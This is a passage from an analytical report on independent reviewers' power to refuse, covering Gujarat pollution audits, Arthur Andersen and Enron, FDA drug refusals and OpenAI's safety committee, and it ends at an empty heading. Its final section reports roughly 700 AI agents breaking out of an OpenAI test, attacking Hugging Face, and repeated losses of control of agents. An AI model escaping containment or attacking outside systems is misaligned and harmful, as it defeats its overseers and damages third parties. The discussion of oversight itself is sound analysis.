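Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a plant chooses its auditor, re-checks have less effect because the auditor still wants the plant to hire him again. If nobody re-checks the readings, a plant can bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. This is plausible, though the experiment did not test it. The ordinary system offers another clue, because auditors misreported more than a quarter of the readings despite compulsory rotation and a threat of decertification. Rotation forced a plant to change audit firms, but the plant still chose the next one.

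In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors across the state, using software that gives neither regulators nor auditors any say in the assignments. According to J-PAL, plants again pay for their own audits, but the price is fixed, so a plant can't choose its auditor or pay more for a more favorable report. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then, and the original experiment lasted only two years. Its designers warned that the gains might shrink over time, for instance if re-checkers began colluding with auditors.

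India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among an auditor's tasks, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Anyone drafting such rules for factories or AI developers has to decide separately who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether the fee can depend on the findings.

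### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy trader Enron and sold it consulting services. Enron's payments to Andersen reached $1 million a week, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Enron used partnerships to keep billions of dollars of debt out of its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001.

In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and considered whether the size of the fees alone might create a "perceived independence issue". They also discussed Enron's hidden financing. Fox News (2015) reports that they judged the risks manageable and kept the client. That August Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, took her concerns about Enron's partnerships to Andersen, but the firm still did not resign.

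Andersen said the meeting was just a standard annual review of whether to retain a client, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. Andersen's chief executive denied that the money had made the firm less vigilant. A careful firm should hold such reviews, and the notes don't prove that fees decided the outcome. But they show that the partners knew about both the fees and the accounting risks ten months before the bankruptcy, so a lack of information doesn't explain their decision well.

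Andersen also had an internal check, the Professional Standards Group, whose specialists advised its auditors on difficult accounting questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* reports that one of them, Carl Bass, objected to Enron's methods from 1999 on. He was uneasy that Enron was using its own stock to back contracts meant to protect it against losses. He also questioned whether it could report a $50 million gain on a video-on-demand deal with Blockbuster.

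Bass testified that he lost his role in auditing an Enron subsidiary in 1999 because the company found him "too rule-oriented", according to Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*. In 2001 Enron complained again, and the standards group took him off all Enron matters. An Andersen executive's handwritten notes, quoted in Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*, include the line "Client sees need to replace Carl". Because Andersen replaced him, Enron did not have to change audit firms to get a more agreeable reviewer.

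Bass might not have stopped the fraud if he had stayed. Another Andersen partner testified that David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, and his team had ignored the group's advice on the partnerships. Like the FAA specialists whose managers sided with Boeing, the group could only advise. Much of this evidence comes from a criminal case against Andersen, in which witnesses had reason to distance themselves from Duncan. The notes and emails are stronger evidence because their writers did not know that Enron would collapse.

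### Why a qualified opinion is hard to issue

An auditor who doubts a company's accounts can ask management to correct them, resign, or issue a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for a stated problem. If she doubts that the company will survive the next year, she can add a going-concern warning. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, generally does not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has qualified them for breaking accounting rules. The company must then fix the problem or miss its filing deadline, and if it misses the deadline, lenders may demand their money back. A trading company such as Enron is in greater danger, because other traders can stop dealing with it as soon as they doubt that it will pay.

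An auditor's objection can therefore help cause a collapse. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of failing if its auditor approves the accounts and a 50% chance if she objects (both figures are invented). Her objection raises the chance of failure by 30 percentage points. She loses the company's future fees if it fails, and may lose them even if it survives, since it can hire someone else. In the earlier inequality, her objection raises both C, the harm to the organization, and k, the cost to herself. Approval also does harm, because investors keep buying shares at a price based on false accounts.

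This problem usually gets worse with time. An auditor who lets small problems pass to protect a client can reach a point where any honest opinion would ruin the client. If Andersen had rejected the Blockbuster gain in 2000, Enron would have reported a smaller profit but would probably have survived. In November 2001 Enron corrected several years of accounts at once, and within a month it was bankrupt.

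### Audit committees and partner rotation

American regulators and legislators responded within months. The SEC proposed a new oversight board for auditors in June 2002, according to *Enron*, Anderson's (2003) chronology for Congress. In July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created such a board to inspect and discipline auditors of listed companies. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and supervising the auditor, and required the partner leading an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years.

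Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. It also did not go as far as Gujarat later did. The company still pays its auditor, and the committee that chooses the auditor consists of the company's own directors, some of whom may owe their seats to the chief executive.

Research on partner rotation has produced mixed results. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data on the corrections auditors made before companies published their accounts. Auditors made more corrections in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon examine the files has a reason to be careful. But *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021),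 which used the American oversight board's data, found no evidence that audit quality declined during a partner's term and little sign that a new partner improved it. The American finding fits what happened in Gujarat's ordinary system, since a new partner inherits the firm's interest in keeping the client.

The evidence for independent audit committees is somewhat better, though it predates the act. In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals*, Carcello and Neal (2003) found that companies with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss an auditor who had just issued a first going-concern warning. An independent committee lowers k, because an auditor who objects is more likely to keep the client. But companies chose their own committees, and those with independent ones may have treated auditors better for other reasons.

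### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Many economists expect auditors to discipline themselves. An audit is valuable to a company only if investors believe it, so a firm known for approving anything would struggle to sell its audits. A large firm should be especially careful, since it can lose all its clients after one scandal. Andersen's collapse supports this, as clients left in large numbers in 2002 and it stopped auditing listed companies that year. However, it was also convicted of obstructing justice, a verdict the Supreme Court overturned in 2005, so loss of reputation was not the only cause.

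A Japanese case separates reputation from legal risk more clearly, because investors in Japan rarely sued auditors. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) found that ChuoAoyama, a large audit firm, lost about a quarter of its clients after it was caught up in an accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that American auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to issue going-concern warnings, which is direct evidence against the idea that fees corrupt auditors.

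The Gujarat experiment may therefore overstate the problem for financial auditors. Its auditors were small firms reporting to a regulator that hardly used their work, so honesty earned them little. Even there, Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors charged more. They accept that reputation works better in markets with a few large firms, but think American experience shows that it is not enough without regulation. They also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

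The risk to a firm's reputation also gives the firm a stronger reason to refuse a client than it gives the partner in charge of the audit. Suppose that one client brings in 1% of a firm's income but 80% of the lead partner's, and that approving its doubtful accounts carries a 5% chance of destroying the firm. The firm should refuse, because it would lose 1% of its income by refusing and an average of 5% by approving. The partner does better by approving, because he would lose 80% of his income by refusing and an average of 5% by approving. The firm therefore needs specialists who do not depend on the client and can overrule the partner, but at Andersen the partner's team could ignore the specialists and the client could get one of them moved.

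## The US drug regulator as a reviewer that does refuse

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, are in a much stronger position than Andersen's specialists were. They reject a large share of applications, and most of their refusals stand until the company submits a better application.

### How often the FDA refuses

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) covers 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The researchers worked at the FDA and could read its internal reviews. The agency approved 151 of the drugs, or half, at first review. It later approved 71 of the rest, a median of 435 days after the first refusal, which brought the share approved to 73.5%.

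The drugs that never won approval differed from those approved after a delay mainly in the evidence that they worked. Reviewers had found this evidence weak for 76% of the drugs that were never approved and 39% of those that eventually were, while safety problems were about equally common in both groups. In trials of 11 drugs, patients taking the new drug died at a higher rate than those taking the alternative, and none of these drugs won approval during the study period.

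Approval at first review has since become more common. Priority review is a faster track for drugs that treat serious conditions and seem to improve on existing treatments.

| Applications | Approved at first review, priority track | Approved at first review, standard track |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 2000–2012 | 68% | 40% |
| Filed in fiscal year 2023 | 77% | 56% |
| Filed in fiscal year 2024 | 76% | 68% |

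The first row comes from Sacks and colleagues, and the others come from the FDA's reports for 2024 and 2025. The 2025 figures are preliminary. The later rows cover a wider range of products, which may explain some of the increase. RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* (2026) gives an even higher figure, 85%, but this is a share of the drugs approved that year, so it excludes every drug that failed. The equivalent figure in the older study is 68% (151 of 222).

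The FDA still regularly refuses applications. In the first half of 2026 it approved 26 novel therapies and rejected eight, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). It also turns some applications away before reviewing them. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* puts the share at 6.2% of new drug applications. For generic drugs, Lachman Consultants' *Full FY 2025 OGD Statistical Report Issues* (2025) reports 689 full approvals and 1,281 refusal letters in fiscal year 2025, although one application can receive several letters.

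These rates are far above those of the Israeli boards or the college accreditors, but a high rate doesn't prove that the FDA is a better overseer. Approval is so valuable that companies apply with doubtful evidence. The drugmaker Corcept, for example, sought approval for a drug that had done no better than a placebo in one of its two late-stage trials.

### Why refusal is ordinary

The most basic condition is that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. In 1960 a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She could not show that it was dangerous, only that the evidence of its safety was poor, so she repeatedly declared the application incomplete to stop it from taking effect. By the end of 1961,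 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children, nearly all outside the United States, and in 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval.

The FDA can refuse a new drug with a letter, and no patient loses a treatment they already have. The agency finds it much harder to remove a drug from sale. In 2011 it provisionally approved Makena, which was supposed to prevent premature births. A large trial in 2019 found that the drug did not work, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the FDA did not complete it until 2023.

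Requiring approval before sale is not enough to make a reviewer refuse, since Boeing also needed a certificate to sell the 737 MAX. The FDA also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, which must legally supply "substantial evidence" that its drug works. Sacks and colleagues point out that many drugs were refused because the companies' information was too poor for reviewers to tell whether the drugs were safe and effective.

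Suppose, using invented percentages, that a reviewer thinks a drug has a 60% chance of working. She would approve it if she had to be 90% sure that it didn't work before refusing it, but she would refuse it if the company had to make her 90% sure that it worked. The two rules lead to different decisions whenever she is seriously uncertain about a drug. The second rule is the one in Aghion and Tirole's footnote on harmful projects.

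The FDA can check much of the evidence itself. Companies submit data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians and physicians rerun the analyses, whereas the aviation regulator left most of the checking to Boeing's engineers. A company that chooses a method of analysis because it makes a drug look better therefore risks being caught. But the company still designs and runs the trials, and the agency's statisticians can't recover measurements that weren't taken properly.

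When the FDA refuses a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which details the deficiencies and may recommend how to address them (Anderson, *FDA Publishes 200+ CRLs For Increased Transparency*, 2025). The deficiencies often have little to do with whether the drug works. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found manufacturing concerns in more than half of the published rejections (BioSpace, *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*, 2026). Because a reviewer can refuse a drug without ending its prospects, C, the cost of a veto in the earlier inequality, is lower than it is for an accreditor whose refusal closes a college.

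A refusal can still do serious harm to a company and its patients. BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Corcept and Outlook Filings, Crushing Stock Prices* (2026) reports that Corcept's shares fell 50% on the day the agency's refusal became public, and a delay of 435 days is a long time for a patient with advanced cancer. But the reviewer does not work for Corcept or own its shares. The company did not appoint her, can't dismiss her and can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator. It can sue the agency, but federal law generally protects individual employees from damages claims over their official decisions. For her, k is therefore much smaller than it was for Mittal at Ben & Jerry's.

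All of these conditions apply at the FDA at once, so its record can't show how much each contributes. The thalidomide and Makena cases are the best evidence about the default, because they allow a comparison within the same agency.

### Publishing the refusal letters

Until recently, companies could describe most refusals as they liked. A 2015 FDA analysis found that companies omitted 85% of the agency's safety and effectiveness concerns from their public statements, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters* (2025). A company that calls the regulator unreasonable may win support from investors and patients who have never seen the regulator's reasons.

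In July 2025 the FDA published a batch of more than 200 complete response letters, all for drugs it had later approved and most already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The more important change came that September, when it published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) describes this as the first public access to letters of that kind. The collection later grew to nearly 350 letters, but it can't be used to calculate a refusal rate because the FDA chose which letters to release and did not publish a matching list of all applications.

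The FDA has followed this policy only intermittently. It stopped releasing letters in April 2026 after an unnamed company petitioned against the practice, then published 14 in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026). Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported that releases appeared to have stopped again by November 12. But by December 2 the agency had posted two prominent refusals from November, one of them for Summit Therapeutics' lung cancer drug. Investors could now compare that letter with Summit's earlier announcement, described by Hobbs (2026) in *Watchdog Wednesday*, that the FDA wanted proof of longer survival, which no approved treatment for those patients had shown.

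### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA does not always insist on good evidence. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, its Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis suggested they would fail. Additional data later showed a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency's own statistical reviewer also opposed approval.

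The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, and three of the advisers resigned. The agency used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign of benefit while it runs a further trial. In this case, the sign was a reduction in amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the staff of two House committees, found that FDA officials had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisers.

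Lack of information can't explain this decision, because the agency had the data and its statistician had analyzed them. Senior officials overruled a specialist, as they had at the aviation regulator. They had reasons to approve the drug, since patients had few alternatives and later drugs that remove amyloid did slow the disease modestly. But the episode shows that an independent review protects the public only if those who make the final decision accept it. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, then refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

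### Fees, deadlines and jobs in industry

The FDA also depends on money from the companies it regulates. Since 1992 they have paid fees that now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing drugs, and in return the agency promises to meet deadlines. Unlike the factories in Gujarat that bought their own audits, a drug company can't hire another reviewer, and it pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. But the agency negotiates the fee program with industry every five years and would lose much of its staff if Congress let the program lapse, so it can displease one company more easily than the whole industry.

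The best evidence of an effect concerns deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA was more likely to approve drugs in the two months before a deadline, and that those drugs more often had serious safety problems later. FDA officials objected that errors in the data had produced the result. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. But these drugs may have been harder cases from the start, and a reviewer who runs out of time can also refuse approval.

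Speed has benefits too. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the program had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The estimate of years saved depends on how much good they assumed the drugs did. Because Congress introduced fees and deadlines together, none of this research shows whether the fees themselves made reviewers more lenient.

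Reviewers may also think about their next job. Bien and Prasad (2016) followed doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs at the FDA and found that 15 of the 26 who left later worked or consulted for the drug industry. Bien and Prasad did not test whether those reviewers had been more lenient. A company might prefer to hire a strict reviewer who knows what the agency will reject.

### Political pressure in 2025 and 2026

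Reviewers' independence from companies does not make the agency independent of the president, who can dismiss its commissioner. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026, after President Trump had approved a plan to fire him (Collins, Tinker and colleagues, 2026, *FDA chief to depart after Trump signed off on ousting him*). Drug companies were among his critics, but a source familiar with his thinking told The Spokesman-Review that flavored e-cigarettes were the decisive issue (*Trump says FDA Commissioner Makary is out*). Trump had rebuked him for moving slowly on them, and the FDA approved them days later.

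Vinay Prasad, who had co-written the study of reviewers' careers, ran the FDA's vaccine and biotechnology division. He lost the job twice in less than a year after angering specialty drugmakers and patient groups, according to KIRO 7's *Trump FDA chief is leaving after angering pharma CEOs*. In February 2026 he refused to consider Moderna's flu vaccine, and the FDA reversed itself after the company promised a formal challenge and called for the White House to intervene. Prasad had also repeatedly overruled vaccine staff to restrict access to COVID shots, so political appointees could make the agency stricter as well as more lenient.

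RP1, a modified virus that Replimune developed to treat advanced skin cancer, is the clearest test of whether a refusal would hold. The FDA turned it down in July 2025 and again in April 2026, when it called the data "insufficient to conclude substantial evidence of effectiveness". The Wall Street Journal's editorial page attacked the decision, and Prasad and Makary both left soon afterwards. In June the agency accepted a third application based on the same trial, with a decision due by August 2 (Replimune, 2026), and placed it in a category that normally covers minor additions.

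FDA reviewers still called the trial data "not interpretable", partly because they could not verify how the company had measured tumors. The outside advisers nevertheless voted 10–3 in favor, and the FDA approved the drug in August, according to BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight*. Tumors had shrunk in about a quarter of the 140 patients, who had few other options, so the approval may well have been right. But the main trial was the same as in April, and the agency had new leaders. This suggests that s, the chance that a veto holds, depends on who runs the FDA as well as on the evidence.

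The agency also lost thousands of employees and nearly all of its senior career officials. It still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026), and that month the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner (AP, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Even so, rejections of novel drugs rose from six in the first half of 2025 to eight in the first half of 2026. The numbers are small, but routine refusals continued through the upheaval. When the FDA did give way, a company or patients had mobilized powerful support.

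### Can a reviewer refuse too much?

Economists have long worried more about the opposite failure, refusing good drugs. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress may hold hearings. If it refuses a good one, people die of the disease they already had, and few of their families know that a drug might have saved them. Suppose a drug has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 20% chance of killing 500 people. Approving it would save 700 lives on average, but a reviewer whom the public blames only for deaths the drug causes would be safer refusing it. For her, k in the earlier inequality is negative, because refusal protects her.

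Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after the 1962 reform. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. His estimate is disputed because the number of new drugs also fell in other countries. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that does nothing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, would be more than 20%, because those patients lose little by trying a useless drug.

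The FDA has moved some way towards this view. It approves most priority applications at first review, and 32 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025 reached the United States before any other country, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. Being ahead of other countries does not settle whether its standards are right, since every country's regulator faces similar blame. Organized patients can also make the harm from a refusal visible, as supporters of RP1 did, but people with rarer or less publicized diseases may be unable to.

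Accelerated approval is meant to reduce both kinds of error, but it removes the default that makes refusal easy, as the Makena case showed. In 2022, during that dispute, Congress simplified the procedure for withdrawing such drugs and let the agency require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval.

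## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee after the reversal

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a new AI model, much as the FDA can hold back a drug. But its members are directors of the organization they oversee, and they meet in private. OpenAI created the committee after Altman's failed dismissal, and two state attorneys general later made it a condition of the company's new legal structure. In 2026 OpenAI repeatedly paused training and held back a finished model, so the committee's influence should have been easier to see than in any earlier year.

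### From an advisory group to a board committee

OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team studying the long-term risks of AI, had just left, and OpenAI had broken up the team. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024) reports that the first committee had three directors and six employees, including Altman. It had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. The employees knew the technology better than the directors did, but five of them worked for Altman, so they could not easily have recommended something he opposed.

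That September OpenAI replaced this group with a committee of four outside directors. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The others were D'Angelo, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman was no longer a member of the committee, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* noted. It also gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

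OpenAI's executives also had to brief the committee on safety tests of major models. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, OpenAI said the committee had examined test results before the launch of o1-preview, a model that works through problems before answering. Quartz also reports that the committee would oversee launches "alongside the full board", which left it unclear who would prevail if the two disagreed.

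### What the attorneys general required

In 2025 OpenAI wanted a structure that would let it raise money more easily. Because it had begun as a charity, the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could try to block the change. This made them veto holders too, and they used a graded sanction by agreeing not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

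*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) described a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations". Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the results included promises to prioritize safety and to keep OpenAI in California. The second promise suggests that Bonta also had something to lose by refusing the plan, since OpenAI might have left the state if it could not restructure.

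Under the agreement, the original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It controls a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, by appointing all its directors. The committee belongs to the Foundation. The conditions set by the two attorneys general allow the committee to require safety measures and to halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

Those thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. Management writes them and runs most of the tests. A committee that could only enforce the thresholds could not stop a model that met a lenient standard or posed a danger nobody had thought to include. The committee's wider power lets its members act on their own judgment.

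In a November 2025 Associated Press interview, published in The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. The main gain was that OpenAI could no longer take those powers away without risking a dispute with two states. Kolter described the committee's role more mildly than the conditions do, saying that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The difference may not matter much in practice, since executives have good reason to grant a request from a committee that could order the delay.

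On paper, the committee is better placed than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. It can delay one model for a few weeks without dismissing anyone, which gives employees much less reason to fear for the company. In the earlier inequality, C is lower and s is higher. However, a power to halt releases is weaker than a rule requiring approval before each release, because a model can still go out if the committee is busy, divided or uninformed. The FDA's veto had the same weakness before 1962.

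### The charter clause on safety

Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public mission. OpenAI Group's charter makes an exception for questions of safety and security, on which directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. The clause also protects directors who comply from claims that they wronged investors.

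A director can therefore no longer argue that she had to approve a dangerous product because she owed it to shareholders. But this protection does little against the more likely risks that the Ben & Jerry's directors faced, such as losing their seats and reputations.

The clause also leaves much room for judgment. An executive can argue, for instance, that a release serves the mission because the model will speed up medical research or because a less careful rival will otherwise take OpenAI's place. Someone must also decide which questions concern safety. If the directors treat the length of a test period as commercial scheduling, they can weigh profit again.

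OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried told Fortune that this was "not that consequential" because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He is probably right about the committee, whose powers come from the conditions rather than the mission statement. The change could matter more when directors decide what benefits humanity and nobody has raised a safety question.

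### Did Altman choose the board?

Gioino also writes that "the current board was selected by Altman himself". The sentence appears between quotations from Fried, so it may be her summary of his view. If the claim is true, the committee's members owe their seats to the person whose products they review.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong about at least D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat. The outside directors negotiated the settlement that led to Taylor's appointment. Since then the board has filled its own vacancies, and Altman has held only one of its votes since March 2024.

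The Foundation now has 11 directors, including Altman. All of the other ten except D'Angelo are co-opted, meaning that they joined after Altman first became chief executive. That 90% share is about twice the average that Coles and colleagues found, although much of the turnover came from a crisis that Altman did not start. Still, nearly all of the co-opted directors joined knowing that the board had tried to remove him and failed. The board would have had little reason to invite a candidate who thought he should go, and such a candidate would have had little reason to accept.

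The newest member, Paul Christiano, doesn't fit that pattern. A well-known AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, he joined the Foundation's board and the committee on September 9, 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on course to reduce the danger of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these figures subjective. A chief executive who wanted a board that rarely objected would probably not have chosen someone with these views.

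Outside pressure may explain the choice of Christiano. The agreement with Bonta required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics of the restructuring published on its first anniversary, notes that Christiano arrived about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, and suggests that the appointment was a public relations move. The timing also fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model, in which a chief executive has to accept stricter directors when the company is in trouble. Either way, the attorney general created the vacancy, and the uproar had made it harder to fill with an undemanding director.

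### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all but Kolter and Christiano, also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Two of the nine are finance executives who joined in July 2026. The Foundation could replace the company's directors if they neglected safety, but most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

In November 2025, three of the committee's four members were also directors of the company, and Kolter was the exception. If those three still serve, Christiano's arrival brings the committee to five members, and under simple majority voting he and Kolter would need one more vote to block a release. In 2023 the outside directors similarly needed an insider's vote to dismiss Altman. Here the third vote would come from another outside director, who has less to fear from management than an insider does.

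Some members may also have money at stake. *OpenAI Report Card* cites documents from Musk's lawsuit about OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. A director with such a stake gains when OpenAI buys more computing power, and a long pause in training could reduce how much it needs. Nothing public shows that this affected a safety decision, but a director who owns Cerebras shares is less free of financial interests than the word "independent" implies.

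One argument for having the same people on both boards is that directors who follow the company's budgets and product plans know more about what they are overseeing. Executives may also speak more openly to them, as Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts. A Foundation board entirely of outsiders might have depended even more on summaries. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board could offer a compromise if they learn enough to challenge their colleagues.

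### What the committee can find out

Kolter has "full observation rights" at the company, according to the agreement with Bonta. He can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions, but he has no vote there. Christiano is also a non-voting observer, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

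As an observer at board meetings, Kolter can hear how a safety problem fits into a launch plan, and executives can't easily give the two boards different accounts. In 2023 the outside directors often struggled to compare executives' accounts. But at these meetings Kolter hears only what management tells the board, so he won't learn of a test result that never reaches the directors.

The committee therefore needs its own staff who can read test results, question engineers and decide what to ask for. The agreement requires the Foundation to give it adequate staff and resources. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, said in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. A year later, *OpenAI Report Card* doubted that the Foundation had met this requirement, and reported that a coalition of watchdogs had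 raised concerns about relying on a few part-time directors. These critics opposed the restructuring from the start and give no count of the committee's staff. Kolter's main job is still a full-time university post, so the size of his staff matters.

OpenAI has also reorganized the teams that produce the information. *OpenAI Report Card* says that the company dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including the one responsible for measuring dangerous capabilities. The same people may continue the work elsewhere in the company, but the committee loses a group with a single leader whom it could ask directly whether a model was ready. The three dismissed researchers who wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies in 2026 claimed that former colleagues were afraid to speak, which would deprive the committee of another source.

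### The committee and the Hugging Face attack

The events of July 2026 exposed gaps in both the committee's powers and its information. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

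A committee that relies on management for information can't learn of a problem before management does. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California Attorney General Bonta filed on November 16, OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. If so, monitoring failed first, and a board-level veto could not have made up for that failure.

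The agents were also running on experimental models inside OpenAI's research systems. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, and nobody had proposed one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after Bonta sued, divides the company's safeguards into three stages: containing models during research, monitoring them during internal use, and preventing misuse after release. A veto over release comes too late to prevent harm during research. The committee could try to influence the earlier stages by demanding better containment as a condition of the next release, but it would have to know that containment was weak.

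The number of incidents makes the information problem look larger. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The public does not know whether the committee was told about the rest. If the committee knew, it could have demanded changes before the total reached 80; otherwise, its right to information was weaker in practice than the agreement suggested. Many of the incidents, however, may have been too minor to report to a board.

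No court has ruled on the allegations in this civil case. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found. The attorney general, who relied on the OpenAI Foundation's committee to protect the public in 2025, named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company a year later.

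Bonta is asking for court orders as well as money. The penalty under the state's Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so even 10,000 proven violations would cost each defendant $25 million, a small sum for a company that signs contracts worth billions. An order to change how the company tests models could affect it far more. The complaint quotes Christiano's warning about an "irreversible loss of control" without naming him. He spoke publicly on the day he joined, which gave an outside authority a statement it could use. He could not have done that through the committee's confidential proceedings.

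### Who stopped training and held back the models

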